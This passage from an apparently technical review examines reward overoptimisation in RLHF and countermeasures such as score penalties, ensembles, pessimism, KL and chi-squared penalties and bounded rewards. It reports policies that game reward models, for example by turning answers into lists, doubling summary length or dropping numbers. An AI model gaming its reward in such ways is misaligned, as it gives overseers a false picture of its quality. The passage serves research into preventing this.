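The first term on the right keeps the gap finite even when every label agrees. The second removes the arbitrary constant that could otherwise be added to each prompt's scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this penalty with about 33,000 comparisons, and it did not prevent reward hacking. By the end of policy training, an AI judge almost never preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's, with or without the penalty. This is probably because shrinking all the scores hardly changes their order, so answers that exploit the reward model still score highest.

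Eisenstein and colleagues make different reward models' scores comparable by penalising only $(r_w + r_l)^2$, which does not limit the gap $r_w - r_l$.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, instead pull the sum of all scores in a training batch towards zero. This is looser than Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty: two pairs with scores of (9, −1) and (−3, −5) satisfy it together, although neither pair sums to zero. A pair with scores of 10 and −10 satisfies both penalties, so neither penalty directly limits the gap between the scores in a pair.

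The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last hidden state, so an answer with a longer hidden-state vector can get a more extreme score. Hong and colleagues found that ordinary training makes the lengths of these vectors vary too much, which they identify as the main source of overoptimisation. Their penalty discourages outlying scores, which indirectly reduces the variation in vector length.

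The reward models were tested on new prompts, on answers from language models absent from the training data, and on both together. Answers from unfamiliar models matter most, because optimisation in effect turns the policy into a new model. The penalty helped in every case. With reward models of eight billion parameters, it raised accuracy on difficult comparisons by more than 5%. Policies trained on these reward models wrote answers 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate. These gains were obtained with high-quality preference data, so they don't show how the penalty works when labels are scarce.

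### Preserving what the language model has learned

To build a reward model, developers usually replace a language model's output layer, which predicts the next token, with a new layer that outputs a score. The new layer starts with random weights. During training, its gradients can distort the features the rest of the network learned in pretraining.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the old output layer alongside the new one and train both:

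$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} - \alpha\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

$L_{\text{reward}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and $\pi(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that the old layer gives to the preferred answer. Both layers take the same hidden states as input, so those states must remain useful for generating text. The method needs only one reward model and no extra data.

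Yang and colleagues derive the formula from an adversarial argument, in which they look for a reward that fits the comparisons but gives a low value to the best policy an adversary could find for it. Solving for that policy produces a text-generation term like the one above. They then let the old layer differ from the adversary's policy, so the argument motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

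The table shows the accuracy of reward models based on Google's Gemma 2B. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers. Neither resembles the training data.

| Test | Comparisons | Standard training | Three models combined | With the text-generation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 400,000 | 72.1% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
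| Same source as training | 40,000 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| HHH-Alignment | 400,000 | 73.4% | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| HHH-Alignment | 40,000 | 70.3% | 72.2% | 78.7% |
| MT-Bench | 400,000 | 71.2% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| MT-Bench | 40,000 | 69.1% | 71.1% | 73.0% |

The benefit was larger with fewer labels. On both unfamiliar tests, the new method with 40,000 comparisons beat standard training with 400,000. It also did so with a seven-billion-parameter model on the original RewardBench, by 78.3% to 76.3%. Freezing the pretrained network completely was the worst option on every test in the table, with only 64% accuracy on data from the training source, so training has to change the features, but only to a limited degree.

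Yang and colleagues also optimised against reward models trained on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. With the larger reward model and best-of-n for $n$ up to 405, the gold score rose by 1.5 under their method and by 0.5 under standard training. When they reversed a quarter of the labels and used the smaller reward model, the gold score still rose by more than 1.0 without a significant decline. The gold model and the larger reward model started from the same base model, which may favour a method that keeps the reward model close to that base. The smaller reward model had a different base and also improved, so the shared base can't explain all of the improvement. Yang and colleagues did not test datasets with fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

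### Pessimism, worked through

A regulariser can also act on how a policy uses uncertain scores. Pessimism replaces each score with a low estimate that the data still allow, so an answer needs both a high score and good evidence. For a linear reward, the low estimate is

$$\hat\theta\cdot\phi(a) \;-\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{\phi(a)^\top\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\,\phi(a)}{n}}$$

where $\hat\theta$ holds the fitted weights, $\phi(a)$ the features of action $a$, and $\Sigma_D$ summarises the feature differences in the $n$ comparisons. The term after the minus sign is large if few comparisons varied the features on which the action's score depends.

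In the four-action example from Zhu and colleagues where the ordinary fit fails, people compare actions 1 and 2 many times, but actions 2 and 3 only once. Action 3 is better than action 2 by one point, but with probability 27% the person picks action 2 by mistake. The table shows the result when this mistake happens and there are 10,000 comparisons of actions 1 and 2. It uses $c = 2$, which makes the subtracted amount roughly one standard error. The proof uses a more cautious value.

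| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted score | Subtracted | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 2.00 | −0.54 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 2.00 | −0.64 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The single mistaken label makes the first feature look valuable, and its weight would grow to infinity without a limit on the length of the weight vector. The ordinary policy picks action 1 and loses one point compared with action 4, the best action. This happens in 27% of datasets, so the average loss is about 0.27. More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 do not reduce this loss, because they contain no information about the first feature. The pessimistic policy subtracts 2 from every score that relies on the mistaken label and picks action 4.

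Pessimism can make the policy choose a worse action when data are scarce. With 100 comparisons of actions 1 and 2 and the same fitted scores, the amount subtracted from action 4's score is 0.2, which leaves −0.1. The policy therefore picks action 3 and gets 0.1 less reward than it would from action 4. It picks action 4 only after about 400 comparisons.

The example also depends on knowing the features. No comparison included action 4, so its score is reliable only because it differs from action 3 by the same feature that separates action 1 from action 2. When the features are known, Zhu and colleagues' guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the best policy but not every bad one. Neural networks learn their own features, so developers can't apply the formula directly. The corresponding error bound for nonlinear rewards also contains a term that doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons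 grows.

### Ensembles

With neural networks, the usual substitute for the formula is an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train $k$ reward models on the same comparisons and combine their scores in one of three ways:

$$\frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \frac1k\sum_i r_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_i)$$

Here are three invented answers, scored by five models, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

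| Answer | True reward | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models are right | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One model overrates it | 0.7 | 4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| All models overrate it | 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The mean still ranks the second answer above the first. The other two methods correct this, but no combination can correct an error that all five models share.

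Coste and colleagues used a gold model to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts and reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs. Their five reward models differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the data. With best-of-n up to $n = 12{,}500$, taking the lowest of the five scores or penalising their variance eliminated overoptimisation. Taking the mean did so only when the labels were clean. All three methods ended with gold scores about 30% higher than a single reward model's when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. These figures compare the policies at the end of optimisation, so part of the gain comes from avoiding the decline in gold score that occurs with a single model.

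Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Ensembles reduced it, but stopping it also took a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's performance. During training on the mean of noisy models, the variance between the models rose about 2.5-fold, whereas it rose 20% under the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had apparently moved towards answers that only some of the models overrated.

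Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human labels, including about 22,000 comparisons of helpful conversations. They compared ensembles whose members shared a pretrained network with ensembles whose members were each pretrained separately. Summaries chosen by best-of-n with a five-member ensemble beat the starting policy's summaries 87.3% of the time with shared pretraining and 90% with separate pretraining. Single reward models averaged 85.3%.

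In reinforcement learning, separate pretraining again worked best, but it didn't prevent exploits that all the models rewarded:

- In conversations, about half of the answers became lists, although only 8% of the answers in the training data were lists.
- Summaries doubled in length, and they also copied much longer sequences from the original posts.
- When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

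The two studies differ mainly in the errors they could expose. Reversing labels at random creates errors with no common direction, so networks with different seeds can make different mistakes. In the human data, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model extrapolated this preference to lengths nobody had judged. Coste and colleagues also recorded the gold score during training, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each KL penalty, which gives the policy more time to find exploits.

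Ensemble members can agree without evidence, as in the delivery robot example. When scans always match deliveries in the clips, training a linear reward model doesn't change the difference between its two weights. Five models that all start with weights near zero therefore all assign about 1.25 to a scan, and the variance penalty is close to zero. If their starting weights are far apart, the models disagree. In both cases, the ensemble's uncertainty about scans comes entirely from the random starting weights.

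Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as the number of models $k$ in an ensemble grows, the policy trained on their mean score approaches the policy for the average reward that the training procedure produces, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. If that average is wrong, adding models makes the policy converge on the wrong behaviour. For example, if the models share an error of 0.5 and each also has an independent error of 1, the typical error is 1.12 for one model, 0.67 for the mean of five, and never below 0.5 however many are added.

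Ensembles that need less compute don't solve the problem of shared errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one shared network and reaches about the same gold score as three separate models. The shared network saves memory and training time, but its errors can affect all three outputs.

Most of the evidence on settings with few comparisons comes from simulated agents. Averaging five reward models removed harmful peaks in McKinney and colleagues' grid world, where the models apparently made different errors.

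### The KL penalty and the price of caution

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whatever the source of the reward's errors. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula, an answer that the proxy overrates by $N$ points has a weight in the best policy that is too high by a factor of $e^{N/\beta}$, before rescaling. For an error of 2 points, this factor is 7.4 with $\beta = 1$ and 2,981 with $\beta = 0.25$.

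Suppose 89.9% of the starting policy's answers are ordinary and worth 0, and 10% are good and worth 1. The proxy scores all of these correctly. The other 0.1% are bad and worth −1, but the proxy scores them 2. The starting policy earns 0.10 on average, and the table shows what the best policy earns under each penalty.

| $\beta$ | Good answers | Bad answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
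| 4 | 12% | 0.2% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.22 |
| 0.35 | 59% | 10% | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 32% | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | −0.99 |

A strong penalty avoids the bad answers but also prevents nearly all of the available improvement. The best setting achieves only half of what an error-free proxy would allow. A developer sees only the proxy reward, which keeps increasing from the top of the table to the bottom, so choosing $\beta$ requires an independent measure of quality.

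Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula for the true gain that uses only answers from the starting policy:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(r^*,\ \frac{e^{\hat r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\hat r/\beta}]}\right)$$

A developer with a trusted measure of the true reward $r^*$ could compare penalties before training anything. In their experiments, estimates of the gain typically settled with fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt, but needed more when $\beta$ was small. Sampling can also easily miss rare errors. In the example, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain no bad answer 37% of the time, and the weakest penalty would then look best.

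In practice, training doesn't reach the best policy for its KL penalty. On summarisation and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while three common training methods, including DPO, fell well short. A trained policy can therefore use up its KL budget without the matching gain in reward, as Gao and colleagues also found.

### When a small divergence gives no protection

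A policy can make a very rare answer slightly more likely with only a small increase in KL divergence. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, a policy can exploit this by giving slightly more probability to rare answers whose rewards are enormously overestimated.

Suppose the probability that an answer's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$. Errors above a million then occur once in $10^{18}$ answers. A policy that gives such an answer 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000, although 99.9% of its answers are no better than before. No fixed $\beta$ prevents this, because a policy can gain more reward with less divergence by favouring answers with even larger errors.

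*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward despite a KL penalty, with no more true reward than the starting policy. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher true reward. The paper also measures existing language reward models and finds them consistent with light tails, so the heavy-tailed result does not explain the failures seen so far. It could still apply to other reward models, since one fitted to a few hundred labels might have different tails.

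### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence makes rare answers much more expensive:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1$$

This is the cost of making a policy always give one particular answer.

| Starting probability of the answer | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 999,999 |

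Under this penalty, an answer's probability grows in proportion to its score above some threshold, instead of exponentially. In the example with three kinds of answers, a chi-squared coefficient of 0.051 gives a policy with 98% good answers and 2% bad ones. It earns 0.96, almost twice the best result under any KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, however, about half of the answers are bad and the gain disappears.

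The chi-squared divergence also fits what comparisons can measure. If $e(y)$ is the proxy's error on answer $y$, then for any policy

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(e)}$$

Comparisons of the starting policy's answers reduce the variance on the right-hand side. If this variance falls in proportion to $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, the chi-squared divergence can grow in proportion to $M$ without weakening the guarantee. KL divergence is never more than $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, so it can then reach at most about $\ln M$ nats. Aouad and colleagues derived a similar limit by a different method.

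*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds the $\chi^2$ penalty into DPO. DPO's implied reward uses the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$, and the new method adds the ratio itself. The paper proves a guarantee that, like the one for Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method, requires the comparisons to cover only a good policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) applies the penalty to how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. In four settings, including RLHF, this reduced reward hacking more than a KL penalty on actions did. The experiments used proxy rewards that go wrong when optimised, and didn't test how few comparisons are enough to learn a reward.

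A chi-squared penalty holds the policy back from rare, high-scoring answers even when their scores are correct. If the 0.1% of answers with a proxy score of 2 really were worth 2, a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ would give an average of nearly 2.0, while the chi-squared penalty of 0.051 would give 1.02. Deciding which penalty is better requires further evidence about those answers, such as a few comparisons that include them.

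### Bounded rewards

A developer can limit what the policy gains from an extreme score instead of limiting the policy itself. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a worst-case bound on the true reward lost to errors in the proxy. The bound contains the factor $e^{2R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the size of the largest score. With $\beta = 1$, this factor is about 22,000 if $R$ is 5 but only 7.4 if $R$ is 1.

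Fu and colleagues pass the score through the logistic function before reinforcement learning:

$$r_{\text{RL}}(y) = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $y_{\text{ref}}$ is an answer from the starting policy to the same prompt. The result is the probability, according to the Bradley-Terry model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the old one. Raising the score advantage from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to this reward, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. The policy therefore gains little from the highest scores, where exploits usually appear. In the experiments, answers stopped improving once the predicted probability passed about 80%.

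The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B with about 33,000 comparisons. Each figure is the share of answers that an AI judge preferred to the starting model's, adjusted for length.

| Method | After one pass of policy training | At the best point during training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Squared penalty on scores | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Clipping to a moving range | 0.0% | 70.6% |
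| Averaging the weights of several reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Bounded preference probability | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The bounded reward prevented the collapse and still worked after a second pass, when weight averaging and rescaling failed. It needed only one reference answer per prompt. Clipping probably failed because its limits were based on the policy's recent scores, so they rose as the policy exploited the reward model.

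In the right-hand column, every method reached about the same peak, so bounding the reward didn't produce a better policy than stopping ordinary training at the right time. Gao and colleagues found a similar result for the KL penalty. A developer with few labels may still value this protection, because finding the right time to stop requires more labels or a trusted judge. But the tests used 33,000 and 43,000 comparisons, and a reward model trained on far fewer might start to fail at scores where the logistic function is still steep.

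The bound has no effect on best-of-n with a single reference answer, because the logistic function preserves the order of the scores. The bound also leaves little extra reward for an excellent answer over a very good one. An answer that people would prefer to the reference 99.9% of the time earns only 0.009 more than one they would prefer 99% of the time.
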